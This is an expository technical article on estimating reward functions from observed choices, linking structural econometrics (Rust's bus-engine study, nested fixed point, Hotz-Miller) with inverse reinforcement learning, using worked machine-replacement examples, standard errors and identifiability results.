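# Statistical inference on reward functions inferred from choices: structural estimation, inverse reinforcement learning and approximate value functions

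## What is being estimated when a reward function is inferred from choices?

Inferring a reward function from choices means using a record of an agent's actions, and the circumstances in which it took them, to find an objective that would explain those actions. The agent might be a manager deciding when to scrap an engine, a physician choosing between treatments, or a driver picking a route. A reward function gives each action in each circumstance a score, and the analyst assumes that the agent tries to collect a high total score over time. The analyst sees the circumstances and actions but not the scores, which the agent knows.

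Inferring rewards from choices is called dynamic discrete choice (DDC) in structural econometrics, the branch of economics that fits models of how people decide, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in machine learning. DDC is "dynamic" because today's choice affects tomorrow's situation and "discrete" because the agent picks from a finite list. Researchers in the two fields share most of the mathematics but report different things about their results. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026), classical DDC methods supply standard errors and confidence intervals but require the reward to follow a restrictive formula, while flexible IRL methods allow rich rewards but typically lack valid inference.

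### Where the two fields came from

In economics, the standard starting point is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Rust obtained ten years of monthly records from Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine running or replace it with a rebuilt one. Operations researchers had long derived the best replacement rule from known costs. Rust worked on what he called the "inverse" problem of finding the costs that would make Zurcher's observed replacements the best rule.

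Rust wanted the costs so that he could answer questions he couldn't settle directly from the records, such as how many the company would buy if engines became more expensive. Prices had barely changed in the period, so regressing replacements on prices would have revealed very little about demand. With the costs, Rust could change the price in the model, compute Zurcher's best response, and trace out a demand curve. He did this for two versions of Zurcher, one who looks ahead and one who considers only the current month. Both versions gave the same demand at the actual parts cost of $4,343, but the short-sighted version responded far more strongly to changes in price.

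Economists call such an exercise a counterfactual, and it remains their main reason for wanting a reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its history holds little evidence about the effects of lower taxes. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then simulated alternative taxes. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol made most citizens better off, raised tax revenue and cut emissions.

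IRL began with a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by trial and error to maximise a reward. This works well for chess, where the reward is winning, but badly for cleaning a table, where nobody knows quite what reward to specify. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed inferring the reward from observed, optimal behaviour. They wrote that a machine could use this to learn a skill from an expert's demonstrations, and that a scientist could use it to find out what a natural system is optimising, including in studies of human preferences and animal behaviour. The first use has grown very large. Rawat and Rust cite Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

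Demonstrators are seldom optimal, however, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents a method for noisy ones. It gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so that a driver usually takes a good route and sometimes a worse one. The data were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the real one, against 72.4 per cent for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. The exponential form connects this machine learning method to the economists' model.

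### The decision problem

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In each period the agent is in some state s, takes an action a from a finite set, and receives a reward r(s,a). The next state is s′ with probability p(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards, so a reward of 1 counts as β if it arrives next period and β² if it arrives the period after. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

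The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards when the agent follows the best policy. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a] }

The expression in braces, written Q(s,a), is the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. An agent who knows Q need only pick the action with the largest Q(s,a).

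Suppose a machine is either new or worn. Keeping it leaves it worn next period, and replacing it makes it new next period. The reward is 0 for keeping a new machine, −1 for keeping a worn one (because of breakdowns and lost time) and −2 for replacing a machine, and β is 0.9. The best policy is never to replace. Keeping a worn machine forever gives −1 per period, which is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Keeping a new machine gives 0 this period and leaves it worn, so its value is 0.9 × (−10) = −9. Replacing a worn machine would give −2 + 0.9 × (−9) = −10.1, slightly less than the −10 from keeping it.

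This prediction is too sharp to fit any real record, since a single replacement in the owner's books would refute it. The problem is general, because the best policy in a Markov decision process normally assigns one action to each state, while real agents take different actions in what looks like the same state. Rust encountered it immediately. The simplest model of bus engines implies that Zurcher always replaces an engine at one fixed mileage, but in the data the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300.

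### Shocks that the agent sees and the analyst does not

Rust accounts for the apparent randomness in choices by assuming that the agent sees something relevant that the analyst does not. For example, a driver reports that a bus is running smoothly, or every service bay in the shop is occupied that month. Zurcher takes these facts into account and chooses optimally, so his choices look random only to someone who doesn't know them. Rust rejected the more obvious approach, which is to compute the best policy and then add random error to it. He considered it inconsistent because the model would assume that the agent optimises and then assume that the agent departs from the optimum at random.

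The reward for action a becomes r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock that the agent learns before choosing. Three assumptions make the model tractable. First, the shocks add to the reward. Second, they are drawn anew each period and do not influence the next observed state. Third, each shock independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. When this distribution has mean zero and scale one, the probability that a shock falls below x is exp(−exp(−x − c)), where c ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

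Now let V(s) stand for the value of arriving in state s before the shocks there are known, and keep Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a]. The agent picks the action with the largest total Q(s,a) + ε(a). All the totals lie below x with a probability equal to the product of the separate probabilities, and multiplying Gumbel curves adds up their inner exponentials:

P(every total is below x) = exp(−S exp(−x − c)), with S = Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over actions

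This is the original curve moved to the right by log S. The original has mean zero, so the best total has mean log S, and therefore

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

The choice probabilities follow from the same product. The density of the best total at x is S exp(−x − c) exp(−S exp(−x − c)). The part of it in which action a is the winner has exp Q(s,a) in place of the first S and is otherwise identical. So at every x, action a accounts for the same share of the wins:

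π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / S

Machine learners call this the softmax rule and economists the multinomial logit. Substituting the definition of Q into the formula for V gives the soft Bellman equation, in which the logarithm of a sum of exponentials has replaced the maximum:

V(s) = log Σ exp{ r(s,a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a] }

It has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it, because each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor β.

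If rewards and shocks both doubled, every choice would stay the same, so analysts fix the scale of the shocks at one and measure rewards in that unit. For the newest buses, Rust estimated a replacement cost of 11.73 units. The actual cost in Zurcher's accounts was $9,499, so one unit is worth about $810.

The assumptions about the shocks are strong, and analysts make them largely for convenience. Normally distributed shocks, for example, would not give closed-form choice probabilities. Rust tested the assumption that the unseen factors are drawn independently each month. He found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses, but rejected it for the newest groups and for all the buses together.

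### Solving the machine example

With shocks of mean zero and scale one, the machine owner's problem has two unknowns, V(new) and V(worn). Keeping leads to a worn machine and replacing to a new one, so the soft Bellman equation reads

V(new) = log{ exp(0.9 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.9 V(new)) }

V(worn) = log{ exp(−1 + 0.9 V(worn)) + exp(−2 + 0.9 V(new)) }

Let d be the gap V(new) − V(worn). Taking 0.9 V(worn) out of both logarithms and subtracting the second line from the first leaves one equation in d:

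d = log{ 1 + exp(−2 + 0.9d) } − log{ exp(−1) + exp(−2 + 0.9d) }

If we start from d = 0 and substitute each result back into the right-hand side, we get 0.814, 0.680, 0.705, 0.700 and then 0.701, where the value settles. At d = 0.701, exp(−2 + 0.631) is 0.254, log 1.254 is 0.227 and log(0.368 + 0.254) is −0.474, so the right-hand side is 0.227 − (−0.474) = 0.701, which matches. The second line then gives V(worn) = 10 × (−0.474), or −4.744 with more decimals, so V(new) = −4.744 + 0.701 = −4.043.

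| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | 0 | Worn | −4.270 | 0.797 |
| New | Replace | −2 | New | −5.639 | 0.203 |
| Worn | Keep | −1 | Worn | −5.270 | 0.591 |
| Worn | Replace | −2 | New | −5.639 | 0.409 |

The owner who never replaced now replaces a worn machine about four times in ten. Average costs are unchanged, but replacement is now sometimes unusually cheap, or keeping unusually troublesome, and the owner waits for those occasions. Being able to choose when to replace also raises the value of a worn machine from −10 to −4.74. Foresight makes replacement more likely too. An owner with β = 0 would ignore the 0.9 × 0.701 = 0.631 that a new machine is worth next period, and so would replace a worn machine with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.269.

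### The same formulas from a taste for randomness

The machine-learning derivation of these equations uses no hidden shocks. It assumes instead that the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward, a bonus equal to the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models the demonstrator as maximising return plus this entropy bonus.

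In a given state the agent then chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise

Σ q(a) Q(s,a) − Σ q(a) log q(a)

When the probabilities q(a) are optimal, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(s,a) − log q(a) must be the same for every action. Therefore q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s,a), which is the softmax rule again. This shared quantity equals log S, and the objective is its average over actions, so the value of the state is again log S.

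In the shock version, the expected total of the chosen action is log S whichever action it is, so its expected shock is log S − Q(s,a) = −log π(a|s). An agent takes a rarely chosen action only when that action's shock is unusually good. Averaged over actions, −log π(a|s) is the entropy, which is why the two versions coincide. In the machine example, the owner of a new machine has an average ordinary reward of −0.406, an entropy of 0.504 and a discounted future value of −4.142. Up to rounding, these sum to −4.043, the V(new) that the shocks produced.

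*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) states as a theorem that a problem with Gumbel shocks of mean zero and scale one is equivalent to one with an entropy bonus of weight one. The two problems have the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of observed states and actions. Changing the mean of the shocks adds the same constant to every Q and doesn't change any choice. Many texts use the uncentred Gumbel distribution, whose mean is 0.577, and this adds about 5.2 to every Q when the discount factor β is 0.9.

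Ziebart and colleagues used entropy for a different reason. In their 2008 paper, it was the analyst's tool for choosing a distribution over routes and was unrelated to the driver's tastes. Many distributions match the average features of the observed trips, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preference that the data do not require. They derived the method for actions with deterministic outcomes and used an approximation when outcomes were random. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, later extended the method to information that arrives step by step, and this version leads to the soft Bellman equation.

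One of the 2008 examples shows why the equation has to be soft throughout. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two share their first road and fork later, while the third is separate from the start. An earlier approach put the ordinary Q, from the hard Bellman equation, into the softmax rule. The two first roads then have equal Q, so the separate route gets probability one half and the others a quarter each. In the soft equation, the fork adds log 2 to the value of the shared road, so that road is chosen with probability two thirds and each route gets one third.

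Kang observes that we cannot distinguish the two explanations using records of states and actions. Rawat and Rust find the entropy explanation odd as economics, because it is unclear why people should care how random their own policy is, rather than what it earns them. They mention a possible defence by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which entropy measures the cost of acquiring information about the options, but that theory covers a single choice, not a sequence.

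Observed choices can fit a model perfectly whether the shocks are real costs and opportunities or the owner values randomness for its own sake, but the difference can be large for anyone who acts on the estimates. Suppose an apprentice matches the machine owner's replacement rates exactly by rolling dice, without seeing the shocks, and so replaces worn machines 40.9 per cent of the time and new ones 20.3 per cent of the time. If the shocks are real, the apprentice gets only average ones, and the expected total from a new machine is −10.13, compared with −4.04 for the owner. This is worse than the −9 from never replacing a machine at all. If the owner instead values randomness for its own sake, the apprentice has reproduced everything the owner cares about.

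### What it means to attach a standard error to a reward

In practice the analyst writes the reward as a formula with unknown parameters θ. In the machine example, θ could consist of the cost of keeping a worn machine and the cost of replacing a machine, with true values 1 and 2. The analyst sets the reward for keeping a new machine at zero, because choices alone cannot determine every reward. The data are n observations of state, action and next state. An estimator is a rule that turns the data into a guess at θ.

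An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true θ as the sample size n grows. Consistency is a minimal requirement, and it does not determine how far off the estimate is likely to be in a given sample. If the estimator is also asymptotically normal, then for large n the estimates from many separate samples of size n form a bell curve around the true value, with a width proportional to 1/√n. The standard error is an estimate of that width, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. A 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above, and it is valid if intervals constructed this way contain the true value in about 95 samples out of 100.

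The simplest quantity to estimate is the frequency of a choice. Suppose an owner replaces a worn machine with probability 0.409. In 400 independent observations, the share replaced has a standard error of √(0.409 × 0.591/400), or about 0.025, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.46. Halving the interval's width takes 1,600 observations. Estimated rewards also have standard errors, but rewards are usually harder to estimate precisely. Rust's estimate of the replacement cost for the newest buses is 11.73 with a standard error of 2.60, so the 95% interval runs from about 6.6 to 16.8 even with 3,864 monthly observations.

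A reward is harder to estimate than a frequency because choices depend on differences in Q, which combines the reward with the value of the future. For a new machine, the log odds of replacement are log(0.203/0.797) = −1.369, which is the reward of −2 plus the 0.631 of future value that replacement adds. To recover the −2, the analyst has to know the 0.631. Nobody observes that value, so it has to be calculated by solving or approximating the value function.

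In the machine example, an analyst who assumed β = 0 would ignore future costs and report a replacement cost of 1.369, when the true cost is 2. The fit would not reveal the mistake, because with costs of 1 for keeping a worn machine and 1.369 for replacing it, the short-sighted model reproduces both replacement probabilities exactly. The estimate is asymptotically normal, and its standard error shrinks as observations are added, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. In Rust's bus data, setting β to zero also lowered the estimated replacement cost, from 11.73 to 8.30 for the newest group. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, a later replication, corrected discrepancies in the data processing and found only modest changes in Rust's estimates.

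## What does structural estimation guarantee when the value function is exact?

If an analyst can solve the soft Bellman equation exactly, a dynamic choice model becomes an ordinary probability model, in which each θ implies a probability for every action in every state. Standard maximum likelihood theory then provides consistency, asymptotic normality and standard errors. The main difficulty is computation, and the classical estimators differ mostly in how often they solve for the value function.

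### Solving the model for every candidate reward

The likelihood of θ is the probability that the model gives to the observed choices when θ is the true value. Its logarithm is a sum over observations,

ℓ(θ) = Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ; θ)

and the maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this sum largest. The choice probabilities have no explicit formula in θ, because they depend on a value function that is itself the solution of an equation. Rust handled this with the nested fixed point algorithm:

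1. Pick a trial value of θ.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for that θ, which gives Q and the choice probabilities.
3. Compute the log-likelihood and its slope with respect to θ.
4. Move θ uphill and return to step 2, stopping when no move improves the fit.

Step 2 can be slow. With the monthly discount factor of 0.9999 in the bus study, repeated substitution needs about 23,000 rounds for each extra decimal digit of accuracy. Rust instead used Newton's method, which replaces the equation with a linear approximation, solves that and repeats. His program solved a problem with 90 states in two Newton steps, which took about a minute on an IBM PC.

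Che-Lin Su and Kenneth Judd later proposed searching over θ and Q together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. This produces the same estimate as the nested algorithm, and Rawat and Rust report similar running times when the nested algorithm uses Newton's method.

### The theorem behind the standard errors

Suppose there are n independent agents, with a few periods of data on each, and the true parameter is θ₀. The classical theorem needs the following conditions:

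- The choice model is correct. This includes the reward formula, the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about what happens next.
- No other θ gives the same choice probabilities as θ₀. Choices alone cannot ensure this, so the analyst has to fix some rewards, and usually the discount factor, in advance.
- The analyst knows the transition probabilities, or estimates them from a formula with a fixed number of parameters.
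- The number of agents grows while the model stays the same size.

The log-likelihood must also be smooth in θ and never contain the logarithm of zero. *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 1999) therefore requires every action to have positive probability in every state, which Gumbel shocks ensure.

The slope of one agent's log-likelihood with respect to θ is called the score. At θ₀ its expected value is zero. Let I be the expected value of the score times its own transpose, a matrix known as the information. The theorem states that

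√n (θ̂ − θ₀) → N(0, I⁻¹)

The estimate θ̂ is the point where the average score is zero. Near θ₀, the average score falls at rate I as θ rises, so the estimation error is approximately I⁻¹ times the average score at θ₀. That average is taken over n independent terms with mean zero, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal of I⁻¹/n, with I replaced by an estimate. In large samples, no other well-behaved estimator using the same data and assumptions has a smaller variance.

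Rust cites proofs for two cases, one where the number of individuals grows and one where a single individual's record grows longer. The bus study has only one decision-maker, so its standard errors depend on treating each bus as an independent problem. A referee pointed out that a shortage of service bays could delay several replacements at once, which would violate that assumption. Rust agreed but judged the effect small compared with other likely errors in the model.

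### Standard errors for the bus engines

Rust estimated the model on 104 buses, using monthly records from December 1974 to May 1985. He divided mileage since the last replacement into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. Each month a bus stayed in its interval or moved up by one or two, with probabilities that he estimated from the odometer readings. The reward for keeping an engine was minus a running cost that rose linearly with mileage, and the reward for replacing it was minus a fixed cost. In this table the running cost is in thousandths of a unit per interval, with standard errors in parentheses.

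| Buses | Bus-months | Replacements | Replacement cost | Rise in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1983 models | 3,864 | 27 | 11.73 (2.60) | 4.83 (1.79) |
| 1975 model | 4,292 | 33 | 10.08 (1.58) | 2.29 (0.64) |
| All | 8,156 | 60 | 9.76 (1.23) | 2.63 (0.62) |

The standard errors are large for samples of thousands of observations because replacements are rare. Monthly running costs rose by just under $4 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses, and by about $1.70 on the 1975 buses. This difference explained why Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

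The bottom row has the smallest standard error for the replacement cost, but it is the least credible row because Rust's test rejected the hypothesis that all the buses share the same parameters. Much of the rejection comes from differences in milage, but the choices also contribute, since his likelihoods for the choices alone give a p-value of about 0.014. The 1975 buses were the only group to pass his test for independent shocks, so the 95 per cent interval for their replacement cost, about 7.0 to 13.2, is the most likely to be valid.

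Even this interval takes the linear cost formula as given. Rust tried several other formulas, and a comparison with an unrestricted cost curve rejected none of them. A cubic formula implied that the chance of replacement rises sharply beyond 300,000 miles, while a quadratic implied that it eventually falls. The two fitted almost equally well because few buses had gone that far. Rust showed the replacement curves to Zurcher, who chose the ones that level off at 7 or 8 per cent a month. The reported standard errors do not include uncertainty about the formula.

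The calculation itself can also be in doubt. The 2021 working paper *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* reports the same two cost estimates for the 1975 buses but much smaller standard errors, 0.49 for the replacement cost and 0.12 for the running cost. It does not explain the difference.

### Recovering values from choice probabilities

The nested algorithm solves the model afresh for every trial θ, even when the trial value is nowhere near the answer. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed how to avoid this. The observed choice frequencies already contain information about the agent's values, because under the softmax rule

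log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

An analyst can therefore read differences in value directly from the data. Estimating θ also requires knowing how those differences depend on the rewards. The choice frequencies help here too, because they describe what the agent will do in the future. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = z(s,a)·θ, then Q has the form

Q(s,a) = h(s,a)·θ + g(s,a)

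where h is the expected discounted total of each feature and g is the expected discounted total of the shocks from next period on. They satisfy

h(s,a) = z(s,a) + β E[h(s′,a′) | s,a]

g(s,a) = β E[−log π(a′|s′) + g(s′,a′) | s,a]

with a′ following the observed choice probabilities. As before, −log π(a′|s′) is the average shock of the chosen action. Neither equation contains θ, so the analyst solves them once, as linear systems, and then estimates θ as in a static choice problem.

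In the machine example, let θ₁ be the wear cost (truly 1) and θ₂ the replacement cost (truly 2). The choice probabilities from the previous section determine the discounted totals. Starting with a new machine rather than a worn one saves 0.499 periods of running a worn machine and 0.174 replacements, but forgoes 0.145 units of favourable shocks. The value gap is therefore

V(new) − V(worn) = 0.499θ₁ + 0.174θ₂ − 0.145

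The log odds of replacement are −1.369 for a new machine and −0.369 for a worn one, so

−1.369 = −θ₂ + 0.9(0.499θ₁ + 0.174θ₂ − 0.145)

−0.369 = θ₁ − θ₂ + 0.9(0.499θ₁ + 0.174θ₂ − 0.145)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives θ₁ = 1, and the first line then gives θ₂ = 2, up to rounding.

### Pseudo-likelihood and its iteration

With 90 mileage intervals and two cost parameters, no θ will satisfy every such equation exactly. The analyst can instead choose the θ that maximises the log-likelihood, holding h and g at their estimates. This is a pseudo-likelihood because the value of the future is calculated from the observed choice frequencies rather than from the behaviour that θ implies.

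The estimate can be poor in small samples because the frequencies are noisy. In the bus data, the raw replacement rate at very high mileages can jump between 0 and 1 because of a single bus. Aguirregabiria and Mira therefore compute the choice probabilities implied by the first estimate of θ, use them to recalculate the value of the future, and estimate θ again. If repeating these steps converges, the result maximises the same likelihood of choices as the nested algorithm. The method reverses the order of the loops. It fully re-estimates θ between single updates of the policy, so it solves the dynamic problem only gradually.

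The published version, *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2002), proves that every estimate in the sequence, from the first to the limit, has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate. For this pseudo-likelihood, the theorem implies that the first step's efficiency loss, which Rawat and Rust attribute to noise in the choice frequencies, disappears in large samples, though it can be substantial in smaller ones. In simulations based on the bus model, Aguirregabiria and Mira found that a second step improved precision a great deal, while continuing to maximum likelihood added little, even when the initial choice probabilities were very inaccurate.

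### Which first-stage errors matter

The 2002 result holds because the agent's policy is optimal, and slightly changing an optimal policy has no first-order effect on its value. Small errors in the estimated choice probabilities therefore have almost no effect on the calculated value of the future, and therefore on the estimate of θ. Aguirregabiria and Mira prove that the relevant derivatives are zero at the true choice probabilities.

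The machine example shows how small the effect is. Suppose the analyst has the correct log odds but calculates the future using a replacement probability of 0.459 for worn machines, when the true value is 0.409. The estimated replacement cost is then 2.005, and if the analyst uses 0.509 instead, it is 2.018. Doubling the error in the probability roughly quadruples its effect on the estimate, so small errors have a negligible effect.

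Transition probabilities behave differently because the agent has not optimised over them. In the example, a new machine that the owner keeps always becomes worn. An analyst who put this probability at 0.95 would underestimate both costs by 0.032, and at 0.90 by 0.063, so the bias is proportional to the error. If the analyst had to estimate such a probability, the variance of each cost estimate would increase by about (0.63 × the probability's standard error)², provided the estimation errors are independent. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, stress that transition estimates affect the variance of θ even when states are discrete.

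The treatment of transitions also separates partial from full maximum likelihood. The full log-likelihood has a term for choices and a term for transitions:

Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log p(s′|s,a)

Partial maximum likelihood estimates the transition probabilities first and then maximises the first sum with those estimates held fixed. Full maximum likelihood estimates everything together, so choices can also inform the transition estimates. For instance, an owner who replaces engines early may expect mileage to build up quickly. Using choices in this way makes the estimates more precise if the agent's beliefs are correct, but if those beliefs are wrong, it can distort the transition estimates as well.

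Adusumilli and Eckardt point out that both the iterated pseudo-likelihood and the usual nested fixed point estimator are equivalent to partial maximum likelihood, so neither is fully efficient when transitions are unknown. In the bus study, Rust estimated the transitions and then the costs. The standard errors from the second stage ignore the uncertainty in the first, so he then maximised the full likelihood, using the earlier estimates as starting values. This last step made almost no difference to the estimates or their standard errors in his data.

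### Standard errors in the machine example

Suppose the analyst observes 1,000 independent decisions about new machines and 1,000 about worn ones, and knows the transitions. Let p and q be the replacement probabilities for new and worn machines, 0.203 and 0.409. Replacement leads to the same future from either state, so the value gap is simply log(q/p). This gives explicit formulas for both costs:

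θ₁ = log[q/(1−q)] − log[p/(1−p)]

θ₂ = 0.9 log(q/p) − log[p/(1−p)]

The analyst inserts the observed frequencies. There are two parameters and two probabilities, so the nested algorithm and the pseudo-likelihood give this same answer.

The delta method turns uncertainty in the frequencies into uncertainty about the costs. For small errors, each cost changes by the sum of the two frequency errors, each multiplied by the cost's slope with respect to that frequency. Its variance is therefore the sum of the two frequency variances, each multiplied by the corresponding squared slope. The frequencies have variances p(1−p)/1,000 = 0.000162 and q(1−q)/1,000 = 0.000242.

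| Cost | Slope in p | Slope in q | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wear, θ₁ | −6.19 | 4.14 | 0.0103 | 0.102 |
| Replacement, θ₂ | −10.62 | 2.20 | 0.0194 | 0.139 |

In a typical sample, the 95 per cent intervals would run from about 0.80 to 1.20 for the wear cost and 1.73 to 2.27 for the replacement cost. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.91, because a chance shortage of replacements among new machines raises both. The estimated difference between the costs is therefore more precise than either estimate, with a standard error of 0.064.

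Setting β to zero gives the wrong replacement cost, 1.369, with a standard error of only 0.079. The short-sighted model looks more precise because it has no future value to estimate. In the bus data, setting β to zero likewise cut the standard error of the newer buses' replacement cost from 2.60 to 1.04.

### Why exact solution fails in large state spaces

Solving the model exactly requires computing a value for every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. One variable with 90 levels gives 90 states, two give 8,100, and three give 729,000. According to Rawat and Rust, a Newton step takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, unless the problem has special structure. Without such structure, going from one variable to two multiplies the work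 per step by 90³, or 729,000, and the nested algorithm has to repeat these steps for each trial θ.

Continuous variables such as income or price have infinitely many values. The analyst can divide them into intervals, as Rust did with mileage, but then the solution is exact only for an approximate model. Rust found almost the same replacement cost for the newer buses with 175 intervals as with 90, but he accepted a referee's point that the theorem assumes an exact solution and that the choice of grid could affect the distribution of the estimates. A fine grid over many variables usually takes too much computation. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Chee-Seng Chow and John Tsitsiklis that, for general problems with continuous states and choices, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables for any algorithm. Problems with only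 a few actions may be easier, but researchers still dispute how much random sampling of states can help.

Hotz and Miller's approach avoids solving the model repeatedly, but it still needs choice and transition probabilities throughout the state space. Kang notes that the error of a flexible transition estimate shrinks more slowly as the number of variables d increases, at a rate like n^(−c/d), where c depends on how smooth the true function is. If the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), then with 10,000 observations, ignoring constants, it is about 0.1, while the standard error of θ is about 0.01. Transition errors affect θ in direct proportion, so the bias is about ten times the reported standard error, and this ratio grows with more data. For this reason, Adusumilli and Eckardt conclude that existing two-step estimators lose root-n consistency when states are continuous, unless the analyst adds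 a correction or assumes a formula for the transitions.

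## Which features of the reward can choices reveal?

The theorem behind the standard errors requires that no other θ gives the same choice probabilities as the true one. If the reward can take any form, this requirement always fails, because many rewards produce exactly the same choice probabilities and cannot be told apart with any sample, however large. DDC and maximum-entropy IRL have the same choice probabilities, so the ambiguity is the same in both.

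Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that |S| states and |A| actions give |S| × |A| separate rewards. Because the probabilities in each state sum to one, even perfect knowledge of the agent's policy gives only |S| × (|A| − 1) free numbers, one too few for each state. The machine example has four rewards but only two replacement probabilities.

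### Changes in reward that leave every choice the same

Let c(s) be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − β E[c(s′) | s, a]

The agent's reward in state s now includes an extra c(s) minus the discounted expected value of c in the next state. Each subtracted term cancels, in expectation, the c added in the following period. Only the c of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot influence that.

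To prove that choices stay the same, try Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s) as the solution for the new reward. Adding c(s) to every action's Q adds c(s) to the log of the sum of exponentials, so Ṽ(s) = V(s) + c(s). The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for Q is then

r̃(s,a) + β E[V(s′) + c(s′) | s, a] = r(s,a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a] + c(s) = Q(s,a) + c(s)

This matches Q̃, and the equation has only one solution. The factor exp c(s) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax rule.

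No other change has this property. The softmax rule implies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and inserting the definition of Q gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′) | s, a]

Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂, with value functions V₁ and V₂, lead to the same policy. Subtracting one version of this equation from the other removes log π and leaves

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = c(s) − β E[c(s′) | s, a], with c = V₁ − V₂

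Kang credits this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for DDC models in 2002, and to Cao and colleagues, who proved it for the entropy version. Cao and colleagues also show that, for any function v, exactly one reward explains the choices and has v as its value function. Choosing v = 0 gives the reward log π(a|s), which is useful for inference when the reward has no fixed formula.

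In the machine example, take c(new) = 0 and c(worn) = 1. The original rewards are 0 for keeping a new machine, −1 for keeping a worn one and −2 for replacing either. The alternative rewards are −0.9 for keeping either machine, −2 for replacing a new one and −1 for replacing a worn one. Under both sets, the owner replaces a new machine with probability 0.203 and a worn one with probability 0.409, but the two sets imply opposite preferences over which machine to have. With the original rewards, a worn machine costs more to run, and the owner would rather have a new one, since V(new) − V(worn) is 0.701. With the alternative rewards, a worn machine costs the same to run as a new one and less to replace, so the difference is −0.299 and the owner would rather have the worn one.

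The ambiguity is worse when the agent follows the hard Bellman equation. Cao and colleagues point out that a constant reward then makes every action optimal, so it fits any record of choices. Softmax choices are more informative because their frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another, in units of the shock.

### Restrictions that select one reward

The usual remedy in econometrics is an anchor action, an action whose reward the analyst claims to know in every state. This supplies exactly one number per state. Kang's proof that it is enough also gives a recipe. Write a* for the anchor action. Rearranging the formula for r gives

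V(s) = r(s,a*) − log π(a*|s) + β E[V(s′) | s, a*]

Everything here is known except V, so the analyst solves a linear equation for V and substitutes it into the formula for r to get the other rewards.

With replacement as the anchor and its reward set to −2 in both states, the equation for a new machine is V(new) = −2 + 1.596 + 0.9 V(new), where 1.596 is −log 0.203. This gives V(new) = −4.04, and the equation for a worn machine gives V(worn) = −4.74. The formula then gives a reward of 0 for keeping a new machine and −1 for keeping a worn one, as it should. Using keeping as the anchor instead, with a reward of −0.9 in both states, gives the alternative rewards from the same data.

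Using an anchor action is a special case of a restriction studied by van der Laan and colleagues. They fix the average reward in each state, weighting the actions by any chosen reference policy, and prove that exactly one reward satisfies this restriction and fits the choices. Putting all the weight on one action makes it the anchor. Another common choice is to weight the actions equally and set the average to zero. This table shows the results for the machine.

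| Restriction | Keep new | Keep worn | Replace new | Replace worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing gives −2 in both states | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Keeping gives −0.9 in both states | −0.9 | −0.9 | −2 | −1 |
| Rewards average zero in each state | 0.775 | 0.275 | −0.775 | −0.275 |

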